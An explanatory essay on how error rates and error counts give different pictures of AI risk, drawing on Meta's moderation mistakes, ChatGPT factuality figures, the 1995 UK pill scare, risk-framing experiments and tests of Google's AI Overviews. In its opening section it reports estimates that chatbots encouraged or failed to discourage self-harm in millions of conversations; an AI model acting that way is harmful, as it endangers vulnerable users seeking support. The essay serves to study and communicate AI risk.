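# Error rates and error counts in judging the risk of widely used AI systems

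## What a rate and a count each measure

An error rate is the number of errors an AI system makes divided by the number of opportunities it had to make them. An error count is the total number of errors in a stated period, such as a day. The two figures leave much the same impression of a product with a few thousand users, but not of one with hundreds of millions. From the same records, a company can report that such a system almost never makes errors and a critic can report that it makes hundreds of thousands a day, both truthfully.

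Both figures are public for content moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta uses automated systems and human reviewers to remove posts that break its rules, and some of the posts they remove break no rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put these mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything people produced on the two platforms that quarter. Hannah Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gave the company's totals for the same quarter as more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, an average of about 570,000 a day across the two. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results, have also been described by both an error rate and an error count.

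The error count is the error rate multiplied by exposure, meaning how much people use a system and so how many opportunities for error there are. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Meta's platforms that quarter, and a very small fraction of that is still tens of millions. For chatbots and search engines, the usual unit of exposure is the query, a single request to the system.

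A count of errors can rise even when a system is as reliable as before. Meta calls its count "false positive volume", and its *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that more removals mean more mistakes even when the share of correct removals holds steady. A rate averaged over a long period, however, can hide a short burst of errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

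Counts of reported incidents are even harder to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that such a count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often each use does harm. They tried to separate these factors for chatbot conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of these conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the count rose by two thirds while the rate fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

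Those levels are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations and applied them to all conversations of this type, on every company's chatbot. The direction of the trend is better supported, though still uncertain. Their model assigned a 59% probability to use growing while harm per use fell, and most of the remaining probability to the trend being unclassifiable.

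### Choosing the denominator

A rate needs a denominator, the number that the errors are divided by, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice. Meta's mistaken removals came to less than one in 1,000 pieces of content, but they were also about one in ten of the pieces that Meta removed. Someone about to post a holiday photograph wants the first figure. Someone whose photograph has just vanished, and who is wondering whether to appeal, wants the second. (It has barely moved since: Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.)

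The choice can change which of two systems looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart the company published with its GPT-5 model in 2025, gives error rates both per factual claim and per response. Its older model GPT-4o got 12.9% of claims wrong and its model o3 got 12.7% wrong, so o3 was slightly more accurate per claim. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. These differences are small and could be noise, but o3 also made more claims per response, which would produce this pattern because each additional claim is another chance for an error.

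An error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that, on a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and o4-mini 75%, nearly three times as many. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, and o4-mini only 1%. As a share of the questions each model did answer, the error rates were 54% and 76%. A user who can look elsewhere after a refusal should strongly prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the gap is smaller for a user deciding how far to trust an answer already given.

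Time matters too. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and more than 700 million people used it each week. That is about 25 messages per user per week. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one message in 1,000 draws a harmful error, and that errors fall independently and use is even. All of the following then describe the same events:

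| Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Per message | 0.1% |
| Per ten-message conversation, at least one error | about 1% |
| Per user per week, at least one error | about 2.5% |
| Per user per year, at least one error | about 73% |

The error count is 2.5 million a day throughout. The error rate per user can also rise over time without any change in the software. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If the error rate per message stays fixed, their chance of meeting an error in a given week rises by about half.

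*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has a heading that makes the general point, "The Denominator Defines the Question". Mengesha and colleagues propose that, before looking at any data, the analyst write out a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Several such questions can be legitimate for one harm, and writing the question out lets readers see the analyst's choice and object to it.

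### From errors to harm

Neither a rate nor a count measures how errors affect people. Three more quantities are needed for that. Severity is how much harm an error does if someone acts on it. The share acted on is the fraction of errors that someone believes and follows; a wrong answer that the reader dismisses does no direct damage. The baseline is the error or harm rate of whatever people would have used instead, often a human source such as a doctor, a newspaper or a driver.

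These combine into an expected harm. Let N be the number of queries in a period, and sort the possible errors into levels of severity. For each level, *e* is the error rate, *a* is the share acted on and *h* is the harm per error that someone acts on. Then:

**Expected harm = N × Σ (e × a × h)**

where Σ means adding up the results for all the levels of severity. To find the difference the system makes, subtract the harm that the replaced source would have done in answering the same queries.

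This example uses two invented systems, and within each system all errors are equally severe. System A is a general search assistant that is wrong fairly often about things that hardly matter. System B gives specialised advice that is very rarely wrong and that its users tend to follow.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Error count | 50 million | 10,000 |
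| Share acted on | 1% | 20% |
| Errors acted on | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm per error acted on | $1 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $10 million |

System A makes 5,000 times as many errors as System B, and its error rate is 50 times as high, but it does a twentieth of the harm. Judging by either the count or the rate would therefore wrongly identify System A as the more dangerous product.

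The sum over severity levels matters because a few serious errors can cause more harm than many trivial ones. Suppose that 500 of System A's 50 million errors are more serious, and that people act on them 20% of the time at a cost of $5,000 each. Those 500 errors add $500,000 and double the system's expected harm, while the overall error rate stays at 5%. Meta takes a similar precaution when it computes its error count. It removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook in a quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces for violence and incitement. Because a single overall accuracy figure would mostly reflect spam, Meta measures accuracy for each category separately before adding up the mistakes.

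Subtracting the baseline can change the answer again. Suppose System B's users would otherwise have gone to human advisers who gave bad advice in 0.3% of cases, and that they would have followed it just as often and at the same cost per error. Those advisers would have done $30 million of harm, so System B prevents $20 million. Suppose also that System A (in its original form) replaced a reference work that was wrong 2% of the time, with the same share acted on and the same cost per error. The reference work would have done $200,000 of harm, so System A adds $300,000. Mengesha and colleagues also hold that a full analysis has to consider net harm. The baseline is harder to set when a cheap and convenient system attracts queries that nobody would have taken to a doctor or a library. Without the system, those users would have had no answer, which may have been harmless or may have been worse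 than a mediocre one.

The formula needs inputs that are hard to get. Error rates can often be measured, but the share of errors acted on and the harm per error usually cannot, or at least few people have measured them. The formula also requires putting a death and a wasted afternoon on one scale, which some readers will refuse to do in dollars. They can calculate the total separately for each type of harm and compare the results by judgement.

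### Individual risk and population risk

Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person is harmed. Population risk is the number of people harmed across everyone exposed. If a chatbot had a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming any given user in a year, and 700 million people used it, it would seriously harm about 700 of them every year.

A person deciding whether to use the chatbot has good reason to compare the one-in-a-million risk with the risk of whatever they would do otherwise. The 700 is no reason for that person to avoid it. A company deciding whether to sell the product, or a regulator deciding whether to allow the sale, is choosing for all 700 million users, so the relevant figure is the 700, minus the harm that the alternatives would have done. Someone also has to decide whether to accept the residual error rate, which is the rate that nearly always remains after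 safeguards are in place. A safeguard that cut this rate by a tenth would make no noticeable difference to any single user but would spare 70 people a year.

Population risk alone can also mislead. A niche product with 10,000 users, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of serious harm per year, injures about ten people a year. It ranks far below the chatbot by total harm, even though each of its users faces 1,000 times the risk. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes Britain's Health and Safety Executive as saying that regulators must address both the risk to individuals and the wider concerns of society.

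An average can also hide differences in individual risk. In *EPA Memorandum from Henry Habicht*, Habicht told staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that many people failed to see why a one-in-a-million risk for an "average" individual should not be compared with a one-in-a-million risk for the "most exposed" one. Some people face much more than one in a million if that is the average risk, but nobody does if it is the risk to the most exposed person. EPA guidance therefore calls for an assessment to describe the middle and the high end of individual risk, the risk to important subgroups such as the highly exposed or highly susceptible, and the population risk. These distinctions also matter for chatbots, because some people use them far more than others. Someone who sends 200 messages a day has 56 times the exposure of someone who sends 25 a week, and the two may well differ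 in other ways that matter more.

### When a test finds no failures

All of these calculations need an error rate, but a test will often find none of the gravest errors, which does not mean their rate is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed this problem in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They used a rule that they credit to Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If *n* cases produce no bad event and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is about 3/*n*.

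If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can find the *p* that makes this chance 5% by taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time.

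If a surgeon performs 300 operations without a complication, the upper limit on the complication rate is 1% at the usual level of confidence. An AI company that runs 3,000 tests without a failure gets a limit of one in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce a million failures a day, and the tests cannot rule it out. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need three billion tests without a failure.

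The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are closer to 30 tests than to 3,000. Companies also don't necessarily try to sample ordinary traffic. In the safety documentation for an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI said that it had designed its test conversations to be difficult and that the resulting error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". Hard tests like these tend to overstate the everyday error rate, while easy ones tend to understate it, so finding no errors on easy tests is weaker evidence of a low rate than the rule implies.

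Even with ideal tests, 3/*n* is only an upper bound. The true rate may be far below it, so treating the bound as an estimate causes problems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a further calculation. It recommends starting from everything already known about the event and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward. This is hard when little is known. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways to express ignorance, but they give different best estimates from the same 3,000 clean tests, about 333,000 and 167,000 failures per billion queries respectively.

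*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the related objection that multiplying several pessimistic bounds together gives a result much more pessimistic than a 95% bound, and that comparisons between options can become incoherent. For example, a new tool with 300 clean tests has a ceiling of 1% on its error rate, so it looks worse than an old tool with a measured error rate of 0.5%. Yet a tool with the old one's error rate would pass all 300 tests only about 22% of the time.

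## The 1995 contraceptive pill warning and experiments on how numbers are framed

The figure chosen to describe a measured risk may change what people do. In a much-cited case, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on drug safety, warned on 19 October 1995 that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. About 1.5 million women were taking the seven brands concerned, according to The Independent.

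"Doubled" compares two rates without giving either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?*, which reports work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, puts the risk at about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. If these are yearly risks, the newer pills caused about 210 extra clots a year among the 1.5 million women. The Committee could therefore have described the same finding as twice the risk, one extra clot per 7,000 women, or about 210 extra clots a year.

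The Committee advised that nobody need stop taking the pill and that women on the newer pills should see their doctors, as one MP reminded the House of Commons (Hansard, 1996). But Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, note that it issued the warning before the scientific papers came out, and that many doctors received their letter only after the media had reported the story. Dobson (1996), in *Why do we have to turn a scare into a crisis?*, describes a 31-year-old economics adviser who heard the news on the radio and threw away her pills. Two months later she found she was pregnant, and she had an abortion.

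Most users kept taking the pill. The Pharma Letter's *Sharp fall in pill spend after UK scare* reports that use of third-generation pills fell by nearly 60% while total pill prescriptions stayed the same. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) also found that the main change was a switch to older types. The Independent reported figures from an abortion provider in which 41% of women stopped at once, but an abortion provider mostly sees women whose contraception has failed. A small share of users was still enough to produce a large number of extra conceptions. The Independent later reported an estimate of 30,000, which is equivalent to only 2% of the 1.5 million women, and prescription totals could easily miss a change of that size.

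### How firm the estimate of extra abortions is

Estimates of the extra abortions grew from 3,000 in the spring of 1996 to 10,000 and then 13,000. Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the last figure for England and Wales in the year after the warning. The most careful causal analysis is *Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011). They compared conceptions in the months before and after October 1995, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal effects. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by 7.4% and abortions by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 15.1%). At least three quarters of the extra conceptions led to births.

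This is good evidence that the warning caused extra pregnancies. The same test found no significant change after October 1996 or October 1997, when there was no warning, and only a small, unstable change in conceptions and births after October 1993. The rise was concentrated among younger women. The size of the effect is less certain. In a two-month window, the estimated rise in abortions was 6.4%, and the interval reached down to zero. Conceptions rose visibly only from January 1996, which fits the time it can take to conceive after stopping the pill but makes other causes harder to rule out. Because the main estimates cover five months, they don't confirm a total of 13,000 for the year.

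The totals suggest that the warning reduced the number of clots overall. If 60% of the 1.5 million women moved to older pills, and the newer pills really did double the risk, about 130 fewer of them had a clot each year. Thirty thousand extra pregnancies would have caused about 18 clots, because pregnancy carries a clot risk of about 12 in 20,000. That is twice the risk of the newer pills, which is a good reason for an individual woman not to stop suddenly. The harm from the warning was mostly unwanted pregnancy, which is hard to weigh against clots on a single scale.

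Researchers also disagreed about whether the risk doubled. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the doubling. But *A Tale as Old as Time*, a review of concerns about contraception, reports that by the end of 1998 three major studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk and three industry-sponsored ones had not.

The case also can't show how much of the reaction was due to the word "doubled". No comparable group of women heard "one extra clot per 7,000 women" instead. The rushed announcement and poorly informed doctors might also have caused a scare with any wording. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers have to describe the same risk to different people in different ways.

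### Counts that make a risk feel larger

Many of these experiments concern denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the top number of a ratio and give too little weight to the bottom one. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict between intuitive and rational processing*, offered people $1 whenever they drew a red jelly bean from their choice of two bowls. One bowl held 1 red bean in 10. The other held more red beans but offered worse odds. According to Dale and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, 61% of participants preferred a bowl with 9 red beans in 100, and 40% preferred one with 7 in 100. Participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The effect was weaker when drawing a red bean meant losing $1, which is closer to facing a risk.

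The result is less robust than its fame suggests. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, repeated the choice with 166 volunteers in Rotterdam, taking care that nobody felt watched, and only 23% chose 9 in 100 over 1 in 10. In a second experiment, they paid everyone according to their choices, shuffled the order of the questions, and allowed for people making mistakes. The remaining bias was no larger than random error. The bias also did not appear when separate groups each saw only one format, which is how people usually encounter a risk outside the laboratory. They conclude that the bias has little relevance to policy.

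Judgements of danger may be easier to sway than bets. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, participants rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high. The same people rated risks in both formats, according to Bonner and Newell (2008) in *How to make a risk seem riskier*. Their own participants found cancer more threatening at 36,500 deaths a year than at 100 a day, so judgements of an AI system's risk may also depend on the period over which its errors are counted.

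The framing of numbers affects professionals too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge how dangerous psychiatric patients were. A risk of "2 out of 10" seemed much higher to them than a risk of "20%". According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they had read "20 out of 100 patients" instead of "20% likely". Both versions include the denominator, so neglect of a missing number can't explain the difference. Slovic and colleagues attribute it to frightening images, because "20 out of 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients.

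The experiments closest to the choice between a rate and a count are in Jie's *Frequency or total number?* (2022). Jie asked Americans to imagine an urgent business trip to a country of 1 billion people where 100,000 currently had COVID-19. Different groups read the infection figure as a rate, a total, or both, then rated the risk of travelling there from 0 to 100. One experiment, with 398 people, gave the rate as a decimal, and another, with 391, gave it as "1 in 10,000".

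| What participants read | Mean rating, rate given as 0.0001 | Mean rating, rate given as 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate only | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| Rate, then total | 32.2 | 44.8 |
| Total, then rate | 30.4 | 45.6 |
| Total only | 48.8 | 45.5 |

In both experiments, the total alone seemed riskier to people than the rate alone. Adding the decimal 0.0001 to the total made it seem less risky, but adding "1 in 10,000" did not, possibly because 0.0001 looks like almost nothing and is hard to picture. However, the differences in the "1 in 10,000" experiment were small, and a test across all four groups was not statistically significant.

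Each of Jie's participants saw only one version, so the effect can't come from participants comparing formats, which was one of Lefebvre and colleagues' concerns about earlier work. Their objection about incentives still applies, because Jie's participants had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. In another of Jie's experiments, people who read the total rated the risk about the same whether or not they also read that the country had 1 billion inhabitants. Giving the population along with the total may therefore do little unless someone also calculates the rate.

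### Totals that feel small

Other experiments show the opposite problem, in which people judge by proportion and large numbers of lives lose their weight. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane could keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day, whether it went to a camp of 11,000 people or one of 250,000. Participants chose to send it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. (This leaves out the 17% of participants who wrongly believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.)

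In another of their studies, 165 students set the minimum number of lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Among these students, the median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But the pattern largely disappeared when the students saw how many deaths each treatment would prevent and ranked the treatments. A majority then preferred saving 20,000 people out of 290,000 to saving 10,000 out of 15,000.

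Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this insensitivity "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with brightness and loudness, where a fixed increase is harder to notice when the starting level is high. Psychologists often model such perceptions with a power function:

**Perceived size = k × (actual size)^β**

Here k is a constant, and β is below 1 when people become less sensitive as numbers grow. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on war deaths that found a β of 0.32. At that value, ten times as many deaths seem only about twice as bad, and a thousand times as many seem about nine times as bad. When participants read the same casualties as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the real numbers.

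Attempts to repeat the refugee studies had mixed results. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran five data collections with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The water-plane result held up both times, although one of the effects was less than half the original size. They failed three times to reproduce an earlier study in which participants compared a refugee programme with job or transport programmes at home, and each time people tended to favour the larger camp. In the water-plane study, participants were told that the plane would raise the share of water needs met by 45 points in a small camp but only 2 points in a large one. Numbing may therefore depend on people being told the percentage.

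Rates can also make people underestimate a total, even when they have all the numbers needed to calculate it. Jie asked 94 people who had seen only the decimal rate to estimate how many of the country's 1 billion inhabitants had the virus. Sixty-eight got it wrong, and 60 of those guessed too low.

### Why the effects point both ways

People judge whether a number is large or small by comparing it with something else. Someone who reads only "100,000 infected" may compare it with zero or with the number of people they know, and it seems enormous. A reader told that a plane will meet another 2% of a camp's needs compares that with 100%, and it seems trivial. A number seems larger when the text draws attention to the people affected than when it draws attention to the much larger group they belong to.

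The two kinds of experiment also differ in that one concerns individual risk and the other population risk. Jie's travellers were judging a danger to themselves, so the rate was the right figure to use, and the groups who saw only the total had reason to be calmer. The people deciding where to send a water plane were choosing on behalf of thousands of others, so they should have used the number of lives saved, and the percentage misled them.

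"One extra clot per 7,000 women" would have been a sensible figure for a woman deciding whether to finish her packet of pills, but the regulator had to consider everyone taking them. The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare*, in which the Chief Medical Officer defended the warning, cites public health as the overriding concern. *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*, a medical review, estimates that over 150 million women worldwide were using the pill in 2019. If all of them had the extra risk of 1 in 7,000 a year, there would be about 21,000 more clots annually. The small individual risk doesn't make the regulator's concern unreasonable, but that concern doesn't justify an announcement that many doctors first heard about from the news.

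### Experiments with AI errors

There seems to be no published experiment in which some people see a record of AI errors as a rate and others see the same record as a count. Applying the findings above to AI therefore means extrapolating from experiments on jelly beans, diseases and refugees. A few recent studies are related.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested 500 people's responses to warnings about using chatbots for health information. Some saw a standard disclaimer, and others worked through cards that described specific risks. The cards moderately reduced trust (by 0.45 standard deviations), and cards about health reduced it more than general ones. On average, the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Participants who knew more about AI did gain confidence, but those who knew less lost more trust and gained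 no confidence. If better figures had the same effect, they would make people warier without helping them tell safe questions from dangerous ones.

People also learn about errors by seeing them happen. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) gave participants information that presented automated driving as low-risk or high-risk, or no information, and then showed them a vehicle that did or did not make errors. The information had no significant overall effect on perceived risk, while the errors had a very large effect. People who have just watched a system fail may pay little attention to its published error rate, however well it is worded.

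The kind of error also matters. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) set out to compare the effects of seeing more errors and seeing errors on easier tasks. It cites earlier work in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed at tasks described as "easy". One absurd answer to a simple question might therefore damage trust more than several errors on difficult questions, but error rates and error counts don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

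### Absolute risks when the group is a billion queries

Gigerenzer and his colleagues recommend giving absolute risks, which state how many people in a specified group are affected, instead of relative ones such as "doubled". In their Scientific American article *Knowing Your Chances*, they report that mammography reduces the risk that a woman in her fifties will die of breast cancer from about five in 1,000 to four in 1,000 over some 13 years. Saying that screening cuts these deaths by a fifth would be equally true but much less informative. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, they argue that doctors and journalists, as well as patients, commonly misunderstand health statistics, partly because the statistics are presented misleadingly.

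This is good advice for AI errors too. It rules out "twice as accurate as last year's model" with no error rate attached, and it rules out a bare "36,500 serious errors". But it doesn't settle which absolute figure to give. Imagine a chatbot that answers 1 billion queries a day and makes one serious error per 10 million. It has 280 million users, who each send 25 queries a week, and the errors fall evenly among them. A journalist could accurately report any of the following:

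- One serious error in every 10 million queries.
- One serious error a year for about every 7,700 users.
- One hundred serious errors a day in 1 billion queries.
- About 36,500 serious errors a year among 280 million users.

Every line follows the advice by giving an absolute risk and a reference group, but the lines may still feel very different to readers. In one of Jie's experiments, with 622 people, "100,000 out of 1,000,000,000" seemed somewhat riskier than the same rate written with a numerator of 1,000 or less, although the evidence for this was weak.

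The pill's risk was given per woman, and each woman decided whether to take it, whereas nobody decides whether to send a billion queries. Of the four figures, one in 7,700 a year is the most useful to a user, and 36,500 a year is the most useful to a regulator. The first happens to be close to the extra clot risk in the pill warning. Both the user and the regulator also need a baseline for comparison, which an absolute risk does not include.

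Printing the rate and the total together would serve both readers, but the table of Jie's results shows that the effect can depend on how the writer expresses the rate. We also can't tell from a rating from 0 to 100 which version leaves people with the right amount of worry. An experiment on AI errors would do better to measure whether people make good decisions, such as checking the answers that most need it.

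A billion queries also vary much more than 7,000 women on the same type of pill. Suppose all the imaginary chatbot's serious errors occur in answers to questions about medication, which make up 1% of its queries. The error rate for those questions is then one in 100,000, a hundred times the overall rate. Someone who asks 100 of them a year has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error, nearly eight times the average user's risk, while someone who asks only for recipes has no risk.

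## Google's AI Overviews: one product, two error figures

Problems with Google's AI Overviews were reported as a tiny rate in 2024 and an enormous count in 2026. Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing the summaries to everyone in the United States. Within weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google responded that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview had led to a violation of its content policies.

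The New York Times later asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test how often Overviews were wrong. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. The Overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to the Times's article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, this means tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

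Commentators reacted to the same test in opposite ways. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) remarked of the 9% error rate, "That doesn't seem like a very 'inaccurate' amount." The blog post *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a "Misinformation Machine"* (2026) started from the hourly total of wrong answers and called it "a terrible situation".

### What each figure counts

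Oumi's error rate of 9% is about 630,000 times Google's one in 7 million. The two are compatible because Google was counting policy violations, which are much rarer than wrong answers. It defined a violation as an Overview with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". In Oumi's test, an Overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. That mistake would hardly violate a content policy. An accurate Overview could also be a violation if it were obscene.

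Google's figure therefore covers some of the most severe failures, while Oumi's combines wrong answers of every severity. Neither figure shows how many errors are moderately serious, such as a wrong filing deadline that leads to a fine. Google's figure also depends on how the company applied its policy and how many violations it found.

In the same statement, Google said that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from web pages in the search results. Google gave no accuracy figure for either feature, so we can't compare its claim with Oumi's figure.

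The denominators differ too. Google divided by unique queries, so a query counts once whether one person types it or a million people do. This gives a lot of weight to rare queries, which together make up a large share of searches. Google reports that 15% of each day's searches are ones it has never seen before. If violations mostly occur on rare queries, the rate per search is lower than the rate per unique query. But a query can also become popular because of its bad answer. Google noted that "practically no one" had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. That query still counts only once, however many people tried it afterwards.

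We therefore can't reliably convert Google's rate into a count. As a rough guide, if exactly one in 7 million searches that show an Overview produced a violation, there would be about 100,000 to 300,000 violations a year at the 2026 levels of use described below. A critic could have made Google's reassuring figure sound alarming by multiplying it in the same way.

### Rebuilding the hourly total

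The number of wrong Overviews depends on three quantities:

**Wrong Overviews an hour = searches an hour × coverage × error rate**

Coverage here means the share of searches that show an Overview. Google has told advertisers that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* also mentions a figure of 5.9 trillion, which would raise every total below by 18%.

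TechSpot reported that users could be seeing more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which is 10% of 571 million hourly searches. That calculation treats every Google search as if it produced an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumed that 50% of searches produce one and that 9% of Overviews are wrong, and got 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or 616 million a day. TechSpot's figure comes to about 1.4 billion a day. Both totals come from the same test of the same product, but TechSpot's is more than twice Chandler's, mainly because they assume different shares of searches produce an Overview, which Oumi's test did not measure.

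Published estimates of coverage run from under 10% to nearly 100%, partly because Google has shown Overviews more often over time. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) put coverage at 18% in March 2025, based on the browsing records of 900 American adults. By July 2026, the analytics companies Similarweb and Semrush estimated 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The post doesn't explain how either company measured coverage. Search Engine Roundtable had reported 13% to 20% a year earlier. The growth was uneven, however, and SQ Magazine reports that Semrush's figure fell from about 25% in July 2025 to 16% that November.

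The type of query makes an even larger difference. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an Overview. Just over half of these queries were about sport. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports Overviews for 51.5% of a representative sample of queries from real users, 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit, and 8.1% of trending queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports them for 97.0% of 499 English queries.

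Estimates also depend on whether they count searches or distinct queries. SQ Magazine describes Semrush's sample as more than 10 million search terms, of which nearly 60% had 100 or fewer searches a month. Each term in such a list counts equally, however often people search for it. The coverage Xu and colleagues measured rose from 13.7% to 16.0% when they removed repeated queries. To calculate an hourly error total, one would need the coverage across all searches, repeats included, and Google has the data to work that out.

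This table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to several of these estimates.

| Queries measured | Coverage | Wrong Overviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trending queries, March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 7 million |
| Searches by US adults, March 2025 | 18% | 9 million |
| Similarweb's estimate, July 2026 | 43% | 22 million |
| Sample of real users' queries, December 2025 | 51.5% | 26 million |
| 499 audit queries, 2026 | 97.0% | 50 million |

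The figure from the trending queries is probably too low for 2026, because Google rarely shows an Overview for that type of query. The audit's 97% is much too high for general traffic. If the 9% is right, about 20 million an hour is a reasonable estimate, so "tens of millions" was at the upper end of what the evidence could support.

### Whether the 9% applies to ordinary searches

The multiplication also assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions, but OpenAI did not design the test to represent ordinary searches. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that the question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI's models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. One question asks which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. In *SimpleQA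 Verified*, a critique of the test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

Choosing questions that AI models get wrong should raise the error rate. However, the models were answering from memory, while an Overview draws on search results. A question that is hard to answer from memory may be easy for a system that can find the right page.

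SimpleQA is also easier than ordinary searching in some ways. Each question has a single answer that doesn't change over time, and OpenAI kept a question only if the person who wrote it and a second person who answered it had together found sources on at least two websites. None of the questions concerns anything after 2023, so SimpleQA doesn't test recent news. The Times's article begins with a search of that kind. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and got an Overview stating that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, just above a Daily Mail article about it. The 9% is probably too high for the average Overview, because so many searches are simpler than SimpleQA's questions, but this isn't certain.

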